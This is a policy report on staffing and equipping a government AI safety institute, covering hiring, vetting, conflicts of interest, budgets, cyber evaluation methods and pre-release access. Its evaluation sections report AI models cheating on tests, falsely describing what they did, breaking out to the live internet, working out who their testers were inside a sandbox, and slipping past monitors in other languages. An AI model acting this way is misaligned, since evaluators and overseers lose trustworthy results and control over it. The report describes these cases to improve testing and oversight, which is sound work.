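Civil services recruit slowly partly because they have to be fair. Open competition and fixed scoring make it harder for officials to hire their friends. But AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates recruitment to the British civil service, and the UK institute brought it this problem in 2024.

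British law allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. Asking for an exemption for each recruit would have been slow too, so the Commission and the institute tried "Class Approvals". The Commission approved a type of role and a selection method in advance, and the institute could then fill a small number of posts within those limits. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used the exemptions. The Commission publishes every exemption for posts above a certain rank. After the trial, it raised the number of posts the institute could fill this way and offered Class Approvals to other organisations.

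The Commission was describing its own success and gave no figures for the number of recruits or the time saved. The design still looks sound because it removes the slow steps and keeps the most important one, checking whether the candidate can do the work. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. A coding test would also make it harder for a minister to get an unqualified favourite hired.

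The AI Security Institute also seeks candidates before it has posts for them. In October 2026, at least four of the eight listings on its job board were invitations to register interest.

The United States has tried a similar exemption with less success. Until 2028, agencies may hire for technical AI roles without most of the usual rules for ranking candidates. But the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. One reason is that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and judge specialists quickly. A legal exemption won't help much if nobody in the office can mark the coding test, which is another reason to appoint the chief scientist early.

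Australia used the ordinary hiring procedures on a tight schedule. Applications for scientist and engineer jobs closed on 18 January 2026, and officials wanted in-house testing by 30 April. If Australian hiring took as long as the faster American routes, the first recruits would have arrived between mid-April and mid-July. The Australian system does help by letting the institute keep suitable applicants who miss out in a pool for up to 18 months and appoint them without a new competition.

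### Clearances and citizenship

A body that works with secret information must vet some of its staff, and vetting often takes longer than hiring. In the United States, a Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Only citizens can get either clearance, which excludes many AI researchers who live in the country. Past drug use can also disqualify applicants, and agencies apply the standard differently.

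Britain's security checks depend partly on how long a person has lived in the country. The middle levels usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. According to a notice for a chemical and biological research post, reproduced on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* page, the residence requirement mostly limits the job to British nationals.

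The UK institute requires high security clearance only where the work needs it. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. Non-technical staff have to meet stricter civil service nationality rules.

Australia's job notices required citizenship for every role, though staff could work from anywhere in the country. This rule further narrows an already small pool of specialists. Australia's Public Service Act lets a department's head hire a non-citizen where appropriate, so the institute could open its less sensitive posts to non-citizens without a change in the law.

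A team that mixes cleared and uncleared staff has to divide its work carefully. In a biology test, for example, engineers without clearance can build the software and try it out on harmless questions, while two or three cleared experts write the secret questions and mark the answers. The cleared staff then become a bottleneck, and the body will have trouble if one of them leaves. Interim clearances, which let people start while investigators finish their checks, can save several months, though some American agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little. Starting the vetting as soon as a candidate accepts an offer is safer than relying on an interim clearance.

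### How Britain passed 100 technical staff

Senior researchers seem to have attracted others to the UK institute. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined as a research director. In *Why I joined AISI* (October 2024), he explained why other technical people should join too, and noted that those who asked about his move were often considering a similar one. A colleague with that record can reassure researchers who worry that a government job will look like a step down better than a recruiter can.

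In its job notices, the institute promises pre-release access to several advanced models, plenty of computing power, chances to publish and freedom from product deadlines. Universities can offer freedom to publish but rarely early access, and companies tend to offer access only to their own models. Early access is probably the strongest part of the institute's offer, though the institute doesn't fully control it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The government replied that it still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's newest model. If companies often refused access, the institute would lose recruits as well as test results.

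Some people will also take lower pay for work they think is important. Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* reported that Josh Engels, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in 2026 for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, after turning down Anthropic and OpenAI. His choice shows that evaluators can win such people from developers, but also that a government body has to compete for them with non-profits, which don't have civil service rules.

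It's hard to say how much special pay, faster hiring and senior leaders each contributed, because the institute introduced all three within about a year of one another, and most of the testimony comes from its own notices and from people who chose to join. The three may well depend on one another, since a famous chief scientist would not have stayed long if it had taken six months to hire each member of the team.

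Technical staff are only part of the institute. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job notice for its director put the whole organisation at about 200 people, including policy, operations and national security staff. If a founder plans only for testers, those testers will end up doing the non-technical work too.

### Who leaves, and where they go

Most of what is publicly known about turnover concerns the top posts in Britain, where turnover has been high. Oliver Ilott left as director in 2025, and Adam Beaumont of GCHQ became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The institute's careers page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung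 appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, whose names appear on de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Irving explained in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving about two years after starting in April 2024, to return to the San Francisco area for family reasons. He planned to set up a non-profit for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and would keep advising the institute. He called the job his favourite so far and wrote that friction with the rest of government had eased over time, because officials give more freedom to a team that produces results. He also used the post to look for a successor.

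Irving's departure was one of the better ways to lose a chief scientist, because he did not go to a company whose models he had helped to test, and the institute kept some of his knowledge. But we can learn little from his case about the engineers and scientists below him, who would find it easier to move to a developer and double their pay. A new body should publish the number of technical staff who leave each year and how many of them go to developers, universities or other public bodies. The figures would show whether it has a pay problem and help outsiders judge its independence.

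A safety body can keep working through frequent changes of director if the senior staff below them stay. The US centre reportedly kept testing models while its directors changed. A body can prepare for departures by giving each main test a deputy lead and by recording how its staff got the best performance out of a model, so that others can still use the method after the person who found it leaves.

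### Fellows, academics and career officials

Fixed-term posts appeal to people who would never choose a civil service career. Britain uses exemptions from open competition to hire specialists for a fixed period, and the 2025 notice for a research director specified a commitment of at least 12 months. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which will place cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. Salvador and colleagues reported that it drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That is about 35 for each place in a cohort, so low pay and bureaucracy do not put everyone off, though few of those people will know how to test an advanced model.

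Short terms can leave many posts vacant. Suppose a body has 20 posts, each person stays for two years, and it takes six months after each departure to find a replacement. Each post is then empty for six months in every 30, so four posts are vacant on average. With one-year terms, the average rises to nearly seven. The body can avoid most of these vacancies by recruiting before people leave, or by offering its best fixed-term staff a permanent post halfway through their term.

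Academics on loan are useful for narrow subjects. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost with the home employer. The Act excludes profit-making companies. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a drawback in a crisis, because so much of the expertise is in companies, but it's a useful safeguard for a body that tests those companies. Agencies can also appoint private experts as consultants. Consultants may not do work that regular employees already do, so they are better suited to reviewing a test than to running it.

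Another proposal is a part-time reserve of special government employees, who can serve for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. A testing body could safely hire a university biologist this way, but hiring an AI developer's engineer would be a poor idea, because the engineer would see rivals' unreleased models and then go back to work for the developer.

Governments can also train officials they already have. Nate Burnikell, one of the UK institute's two directors, worked on the pandemic response, supply chains and a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees. He then became head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to the government's biography page, *Nate Burnikell*. His career shows that an official can learn enough to manage scientists, but not that a short course can turn officials into evaluation scientists.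 A new body should therefore mainly train them to manage projects, brief ministers and question results.

### Shares, recusal and the next job

Many of the best applicants own part of a company that the body will test. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, options or promises of future shares, which can be worth more than the salary. American law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. Applicants from AI companies will therefore often have to sell their holdings, and Salvador and colleagues list this requirement among the reasons AI experts hesitate to join the government.

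The cost varies from person to person. People who leave a company usually lose the shares they have not yet earned, whatever their new employer's rules are. The duty to sell affects the shares they have already earned. If the company is not listed on a stock exchange, they may have to wait for it to arrange a sale, and they then give up any later rise in price. US tax law helps a little by letting officials who must sell get a certificate that postpones the tax on their gains if they reinvest in approved funds or government bonds. Special government employees can't use it, so a part-time adviser may be worse off than a permanent scientist.

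Recusal means staying out of decisions in which a person has an interest. It costs the recruit less than selling their shares, but it works badly in this field. A tester who owns shares in Anthropic could stay away from Anthropic's models and still gain from a damaging report on OpenAI's. There are so few leading developers that a shareholder in one has an interest in the results of all of them. Recusal from decisions about a single company is therefore enough for a former employee who has sold all their shares, but not for someone who still holds them. The Institute for Law & AI also suggests information barriers, which keep a person away from certain files and meetings, but these are hard to maintain in a team of five who share an office.

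Recusing a developer's former employees weakens the team that tests its models. If two of a team's five testers came from the same developer, three remain to test its models, and the two recused probably understand those models best. American ethics rules generally treat a former employer as a possible conflict for one year and let the agency authorise exceptions. A new body could use the same period and let the former employee explain technical details to colleagues, provided that someone else designs the test and scores the results.

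Limits on later jobs are the hardest to set. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as a contract, but it doesn't stop them from taking a technical job at that company. British officials may need permission for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. The Institute for Law & AI warns that such restrictions can affect people's work long after a brief period of service. Most researchers would refuse a two-year government job that barred them from working for any developer for two years afterward, because it would keep them out of the industry for four years.

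A narrower rule would keep most of the protection. Staff who leave could take technical jobs at a developer immediately, but for a year they could not represent it in dealings with their old employer, and they could never share test questions or other companies' secrets. Current staff would have to report job talks with a developer as soon as the talks began and stop testing its models that day. This requirement would burden recruits very little and would cover the period when a tester has most reason to please a future employer.

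A safety body should have a firm rule on shares in AI developers, even though the rule will put off some applicants. Before they start work, technical staff should agree to sell their shares on a fixed date or at the next sale the company arranges, and they should work only on building tests until they have sold. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, so for a time critics could question his position. An ethics officer outside the body should approve any exceptions, because a head who is desperate for engineers will be tempted to grant too many.

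### What A$29.8m buys

Australia's A$29.8m over four years comes to A$7.45m a year. If each employee costs roughly A$250,000 a year in total, that pays for about 30 people but leaves nothing for computing. Spending a third of the money on computing and overheads would reduce the number to about 20.

A better estimate starts from the salary notices, where the middle of the Australian range for scientists and engineers is A$147,500. IFP multiplies salaries by 1.8, a ratio it took from NIST's accounts, to get the full cost of an employee, which here is A$265,500. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and to that total it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This brings the cost per employee to about A$345,000.

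| Assumption | Full cost per employee | Staff if all the money goes to people | Staff after computing and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure, a third set aside | A$250,000 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertised salaries, a third set aside | A$265,500 | 28 | 19 |
| Advertised salaries, IFP's additions | A$265,500 | 28 | 22 |

About 20 people is a fair planning figure for the Australian institute. The American ratio may not fit an Australian department, but the estimate changes little if it doesn't. The UK institute's totals suggest that about half of its staff are technical, and the same share would give Australia ten or eleven technical staff. If the Australian institute instead divided its people evenly among its four teams, after setting aside a head and two or three support staff, the team that tests models would have four or five people.

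An allowance of A$50,000 for each of ten technical staff would cost A$500,000 a year, about as much as one or two posts. That would be worth the money if it kept even two experienced testers from leaving. If the government spreads the budget evenly across the years, ordinary pay rises of 3% a year will reduce the number of people it can pay for from 22 in the first year to about 20 in the fourth, just as they start to receive more models under the proposed law.

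## Building the ability to test AI systems

A testing team of four or five people, about what Australia can afford, can run a sound evaluation if it sticks to one risk and mostly uses software that others have built. Hacking is a good risk to start with because governments have published more about how they test AI systems for it than for weapons risks, and because software can mark most of the answers.

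### Choosing the question

An evaluation should start from a decision someone has to make. Suppose an energy ministry is deciding whether to require power companies to install security fixes within days instead of weeks. It needs to know whether a model that anyone can download could break into a company's office network without help from a skilled human. That question determines which models the testers should use, what the target should look like and how much money their hypothetical attacker can spend.

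The head of testing and an adviser can agree on the question with the ministry in a week or two, without using any computing power. They should write down which result would change their advice, for example one complete break-in in ten attempts. A weak team starts with a famous test and then looks for a decision that the score might inform. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists several uses for the UK institute's results, including policy decisions and work with developers. Those uses need different evidence. For example, a developer needs the exact prompts that got past its safeguards, and a minister needs to know whether attackers can now do something new.

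The type of test also depends on the question. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes six types, including question sets marked by software, long written tasks, and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to work through a simulated computer system. The energy ministry needs agent tasks. If it were worried about amateurs getting help from a model, it would need an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In one such study, non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Uplift studies need volunteers and a control group, so they are a poor choice for a first project.

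### Writing or borrowing the tasks

In most cyber tests, the model passes if it finds a "flag", a short string of characters hidden in a simulated system. The American and British bodies, then called US AISI and UK AISI, ran such tests on OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published one of the clearest public accounts of this kind of testing (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American body used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. The British one used 47 challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 private.

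Public tasks are free and let a new team compare its scores with other people's. But their solutions are often online, so a model may have seen them in training or look them up during the test. Private tasks reduce this problem but take far longer to make. AISI said that building its first year's test suites took thousands of hours, which is more than one person works in a year.

A small team could borrow 40 public tasks and write five to ten of its own of the same difficulty. If a model does much better on the public ones, its training data probably included the solutions. The team needs a cyber expert to write the tasks, an engineer to build them, and a third person to solve each one by the intended route before the team tests any model on it. Inexperienced teams tend to skip this check, especially with borrowed tasks. The American staff had to fix bugs in some of the Cybench challenges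 before using them.

### Setting a human baseline

A model's score means little until the reader knows how people do on the same test. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A minister who had not seen these figures would think a model that scored 45% in biology was mediocre, even though it did better than the experts.

Cyber testers often use a baseline that is easier to obtain, the skill and time a person would need. AISI sorts its tasks into four skill levels, from a technical non-expert to an expert with at least ten years' experience, and relies on experts' estimates of how long each task takes. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each task in competition. Both methods can mislead, since estimates may be wrong and the fastest team in a competition isn't a typical professional. A new body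 could check them by timing a few professionals on a sample of its tasks.

This step needs a domain expert to recruit the participants and someone to run the sessions, but very little computing power. The easiest mistake is to give the human participants less time or worse tools than the model and then claim that the model beats experts. The participants also should not have seen the tasks before, which rules out the colleagues who wrote them.

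### Building a secure test environment

An AI agent runs commands on a real computer, so testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. In the o1 tests, each agent ran in a standard Linux container with a command line, a Python tool and tools for handling files. For cyber tasks, it also had software for taking programs apart. A research engineer can set this up on rented cloud machines, while a security officer decides what the agent may access and who may see the results.

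In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The lessons in AISI's *Incident Report* apply even more to a small body, which has fewer people to notice that something is wrong:

- Internet access should be off unless a named person has written down why the test needs it. If agents only need to download tools, staff can supply local copies or open a short list of sites.
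- Monitoring software should follow each run live and be able to stop it, with a member of staff on call until the last run ends.
- A person should confirm that each task has a legitimate solution and that the instructions allow it, because a persistent agent that can't find one may try something worse.
- The instructions should say what is off limits, but the sandbox has to hold even if the model ignores them.

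AISI wrote that open internet access and disabled safety filters had been common in advanced testing. A new body that copies an older one's settings may therefore take on the same risks. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made since, and said some work remained.

Testers also have to keep information about themselves and their work from the agent. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Staff should remove names, old files and revealing network labels before a test, both to protect themselves and because a model that can tell it is in a government test may behave differently and skew the result.

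### Getting the model to show its full ability

For elicitation, the team testing o1 first ran the tests on a small "development set" of tasks, read the results by hand and corrected prompts and settings that were holding the model back. They then ran the full set, went back to the development tasks to fix the remaining problems, and ran everything again. The early version of o1 had trouble formatting its requests to tools, so staff changed the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Otherwise, the test would partly have measured how well the model formatted those requests.

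The development set has to be separate from the tasks used for the final score. If staff adjust their prompts until the model passes the final tasks, the score will measure how well they prepared for those tasks.

Elicitation can change a test result greatly. AISI raised one cyber agent's success rate by nearly ten percentage points by spending two weeks improving its prompts, tools and design. The improved agent also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the compute the old one needed. Two research engineers could do similar work, and a body that can't spare them for two weeks should say so in its findings.

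The amount of computing a model may use in a test matters as much. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared caps by estimating the longest cyber task, in human working time, that the strongest models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. No model finished the UK institute's 20-hour simulated attack, "The Last Ones", with a cap below 30 million tokens. A ministry that saw only the results from low caps would be falsely reassured about what the models can do.

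Large token budgets are affordable for a small set of tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Running 40 tasks ten times each would cost about $4,000 at the average price, much less than a month's pay for the engineer who runs them. However, the newest models can use more than 100 million tokens on a task.

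To choose a token cap, Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already failed. The lowest point is useful for judging what a criminal with limited money would do, but less useful for judging a foreign intelligence service, which can afford to go well past it. For that kind of attacker, the team should keep raising the cap until the model stops solving new tasks. Not every subject needs this, since on a public set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

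Even with good elicitation, a model's success on a test shows only its minimum level of ability, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. A failure may only mean that the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability.

### Running the test and counting successes

Because a model's answers vary, testers run each task several times, usually ten at AISI. They commonly score the results either by the share of tasks the model solves at least once or by the average success rate of a single attempt. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench tasks at least once in ten attempts, but its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. The first measure fits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the second fits one who would be exposed by a first failure. Comparing two models is misleading if each is scored by a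 different measure.

Software can check a flag more easily than it can mark a laboratory protocol, so AISI has other AI models grade protocols against a scale. It also tested selected protocols in a real laboratory. A new team that uses AI graders needs a domain expert to mark a sample of answers by hand and check how often the graders agree.

Ten attempts are often too few to compare two models. On one of the UK institute's cyber tests, a model finished 3 of 10 attempts and a later version finished 6 of 10, so it is tempting to report that the success rate doubled. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z is 1.96, the interval is:

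(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The range is about 11–60% for 3 successes in 10 runs and about 31–83% for 6 in 10, so the two overlap widely. If the versions were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these runs alone do not establish that.

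| Runs of each version | Range if 30% succeed | Range if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| 20 | 15–52% | 39–78% |
| 50 | 19–44% | 46–72% |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% |

By 50 runs the ranges no longer overlap, but that is a stricter test than necessary, because two ranges can overlap slightly when the difference is real. The usual approach is to choose enough runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of runs for each version is:

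n = (1.96√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the true rates were 30% for the earlier version and 60% for the later one, the team would need about 42 runs of each, or 84 in all, which would cost $840 at $10 a run. If the later version's true rate were only 45%, the team would need about 163 runs of each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

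Small samples are most misleading when a model fails every time. Ten failures in ten runs are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 28%, so they don't justify telling a minister that the model "cannot" do the task. A team would need 73 failures in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

Repeating one task only shows how good the model is at that task, so a team needs more tasks to measure its hacking ability in general. With 40 tasks, o1's score of 45% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so its ten-point lead over the best comparison model is weak evidence that it was better at hacking.

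Software can help a team avoid wasting runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public tests, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reported an 80% saving from a similar method on tests of models that handle images. A team that planned only ten runs will save much less. The stopping rule has to depend on precision, because testers who stop as soon as they like the result will mislead themselves. AISI's tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, where a single success may be the most important finding of the test.

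### Checking how the model got its answers

A transcript records what the model wrote and did during a run. Staff should read the transcripts of every successful run, in case the model cheated, and of a sample of failed runs, in case the test was at fault. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found runs in which the model had refused the task or its tools had not worked properly. An automatic marker would count those runs as failures, although they are weak evidence of the model's ability.

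Cheating can inflate a model's test scores. Hamin and Edelman, of the US centre, searched its old test records in 2025 and found that models had looked up solutions to Cybench challenges online. On one of the centre's own tests, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the marking software gave them credit. This happened in at least 4.8% of runs on that test. On the other tests, the known share of runs with cheating was 0.3% or less, so cheating probably did not distort their average scores much. But even one false success can matter when testers want to know whether a model can do something at all.

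AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI said that, to its knowledge, none of these attempts had inflated its published results. One model tried especially hard to cheat on a task that had no legitimate solution because staff had set it up wrongly.

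Asking a model what it did isn't enough. When AISI asked, models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore had both another AI model and people review the transcripts. A new body can do the same with two free British tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, but the review still takes an expert's time. If a model succeeds in 140 of 400 runs and each success takes 20 minutes to read, the reading takes about 47 hours, more than a week for one person. Teams under pressure to publish will want to cut this step, even though it is the one that most often shows whether their results are meaningful.

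### Reporting the result

The chief scientist should write the technical account, and an adviser should write a one-page version for the official who asked the question. Both documents need to include the model's exact version, the safeguards that were on, the computing budget, the number of tasks and attempts, and the range around the score. For the energy ministry, a useful finding might read: "The model broke into our test network in 6 of 10 attempts, without human help and with nobody defending the network. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 83%."

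The last sentence of that finding matters as much as the score, because a real company may have staff who would notice the attack. US AISI and UK AISI were similarly careful with o1, writing that they had tested an early version for a limited time and that users would probably find better ways to use the model. A report is weak if it gives only one number and a confident headline, but one with too many caveats leaves the ministry unable to tell whether to act. Testers can avoid excessive caveats by going back to what they agreed at the start about which result would change their advice.

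### What a new body can borrow

Much of this work no longer requires new software. In 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a framework that runs tests on different models, then scores and records the results. Its licence lets anyone use and change it. According to AISI, a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Other government bodies already use the tools. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build.

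In June 2026 AISI added its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its technical set-up, with code where it could release it. The guide has five parts:

- Evaluate covers Inspect and the design of repeatable tests.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect covers the link to developers' models, including records of who used which model and what it cost.
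- Run covers the researcher's machine, data and computing.
- Scale covers the supercomputers that AISI uses to host the largest open-weight models.

A small team should begin with Evaluate and Isolate. It will need Connect as soon as several people share model accounts, since one badly written loop can use up a month's budget overnight. It can add Scale later, because it can rent access to most open-weight models from a cloud company.

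Borrowed software also carries risks. If every institute uses Inspect, a fault in it could affect all their results in the same way, and the matching results would look like confirmation. The software also changes often. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released in May, was still labelled "beta". A team should keep a fixed version for each evaluation and repeat a known test after every upgrade.

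Other testing resources have to come from the country itself. AISI rightly withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, because publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train models on the answers. Open-source packages also lack the national security information that AISI says state-backed testers can use. A friendly government may share some of this material, but on its own terms.

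Judgement is the hardest thing to transfer. Evaluators have to decide whether a failed run shows a real limit, whether another week of elicitation is worth the money, and whether a model that succeeded in a strange way was cheating. People learn this mainly by running evaluations and getting some of them wrong, so it makes sense for a new body to make its first mistakes on models that are already public.

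### What the UK institute has produced

With a large budget, the UK institute built its testing ability quickly. AISI (2024) reported that its home department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It had also run a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science*.

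The *Frontier AI Trends Report* collected the main results up to late 2025, and later tests updated some of them.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, third quarter of 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | 42%, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified self-copying tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
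| Expert time to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |
| Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, mid-2026 |

The safeguards figures compare two models, and AISI found that other models remained easy to break. It found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. In 2025 it saw a model complete expert-level cyber tasks for the first time, and by spring 2026 two models had finished one of its long simulated attacks.

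These results are useful, but outsiders can't fully check them because the report doesn't name the models or describe the riskiest tasks. AISI also warned that it might be underestimating what models can do, partly because it often couldn't train them further or give them as much computing power as they could use. It soon found evidence of this. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI later put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, and then found that larger token budgets made the recent trend about 60% steeper. The change reflects both AI progress and better measurement, so a new body should date its findings and expect to revise them within months.

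### A path in three stages

A new body should first repeat a published evaluation on an open-weight model, because it can rerun the test whenever something goes wrong without a developer's agreement. Two engineers and a cyber expert could run Cybench in about three months, including the time to learn Inspect. They should start with a model that another team has scored using the same tasks, budget and number of attempts. If their score falls outside the published score's range, they have to find out why, and they will learn more from doing so than from a matching score. The stage is complete when someone outside the team can reproduce the result from the team's notes.

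Next the body should add tests that larger institutes can't easily run. For many countries, tests in local languages are a good choice. AISI noted that a capable model may be easier to attack in a language that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't understand. AISI's own test of whether AI systems admit to being AI covers only five languages. Native speakers need to write the questions, because a test machine-translated from English may mostly measure the quality of the translation. Because an agent broke into its Medicare portal, Australia might instead test how agents behave around copies of government systems. Either way, the body will have results that other governments want, which will help when it asks for theirs.

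The body should test unreleased models only after these earlier steps. It will then need a larger team of perhaps eight to ten technical staff, a sandbox that outside experts have tried to break, live monitoring, and secure storage for results. It must also work quickly, because developers give testers a limited period before release. The body can check whether it is ready by rehearsing on a new open-weight model. Staff start on the day the model comes out and try to finish every step, including the transcript checks, in ten working days. If they need six weeks, a developer's pre-release testing period will probably end before they have an answer.

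Some governments will find this too slow. Britain began pre-release testing by February 2024, about eight months after the department had only one AI researcher. But it started with £100m and hired 23 researchers in the few months before testing began, which few countries could match. Australia's five-month deadline for in-house testing would have been roughly long enough for the first stage if the recruits had arrived promptly.

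## Getting access to models before release

A body that can test a newly published model within ten working days is ready to ask for access to models before release. Developers in Britain and the United States can refuse, because no law requires them to agree. What the body receives depends on the kind of access it requests, the terms it negotiates and, as events in 2026 showed, the developer's home government.

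### Levels of access

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model itself. The levels aren't strictly ordered. For example, a tester may be able to see the model's reasoning but not be allowed to train the model further.

| Access | Questions it lets a tester answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary user get the model to do? How hard is it to break the safeguards? | What the model could do without safeguards |
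| Interface with safeguards removed | What is the model able to do? | Whether further training would bring out more |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own examples) | What could a skilled attacker add or unlock? | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | Did the model cheat, refuse or notice the test? | Whether the written reasoning is the real cause |
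| Internal documents and staff | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? What did its own tests find? | Anything the developer never looked for |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | What happens inside the model? What can it do on the tester's own machines? | How the finished product's safeguards will work |

To test for dangerous abilities, a body mostly needs the version of a model without safeguards. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published the results of a test called Zero Energy, which uses a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran with their safeguards off, so refusals were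 unlikely to hide their ability.

But the result doesn't show what a paying customer could do. OpenAI responded that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A body should therefore ask for both versions and state which one produced each result.

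Fine-tuning access matters most when attackers may get the weights, because they could then train the safeguards away. Reasoning traces help staff catch cheating, but developers often show customers only a summary, so the safety body should ask for the full text in its access agreement.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators and gave an unusually detailed public account of the internal access they would get. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and talks with the engineers, depending on the task. Apollo Research, for example, will see training data and records of flagged behaviour to judge whether a model could secretly work against its developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. Testers could hardly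 judge this through an interface, because much of the evidence is in the company's files. A government body can use OpenAI's list as its opening request, since a developer that gives this access to private evaluators can't easily call it impossible.

Few new bodies should ask for a copy of the weights. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If the companies can't prevent such a theft, a body with one or two security officers has little chance of doing so. Its staff could instead examine the model on the developer's premises, as researchers from Goodfire, another of the four evaluators, will do at OpenAI.

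### Terms to settle before the first test

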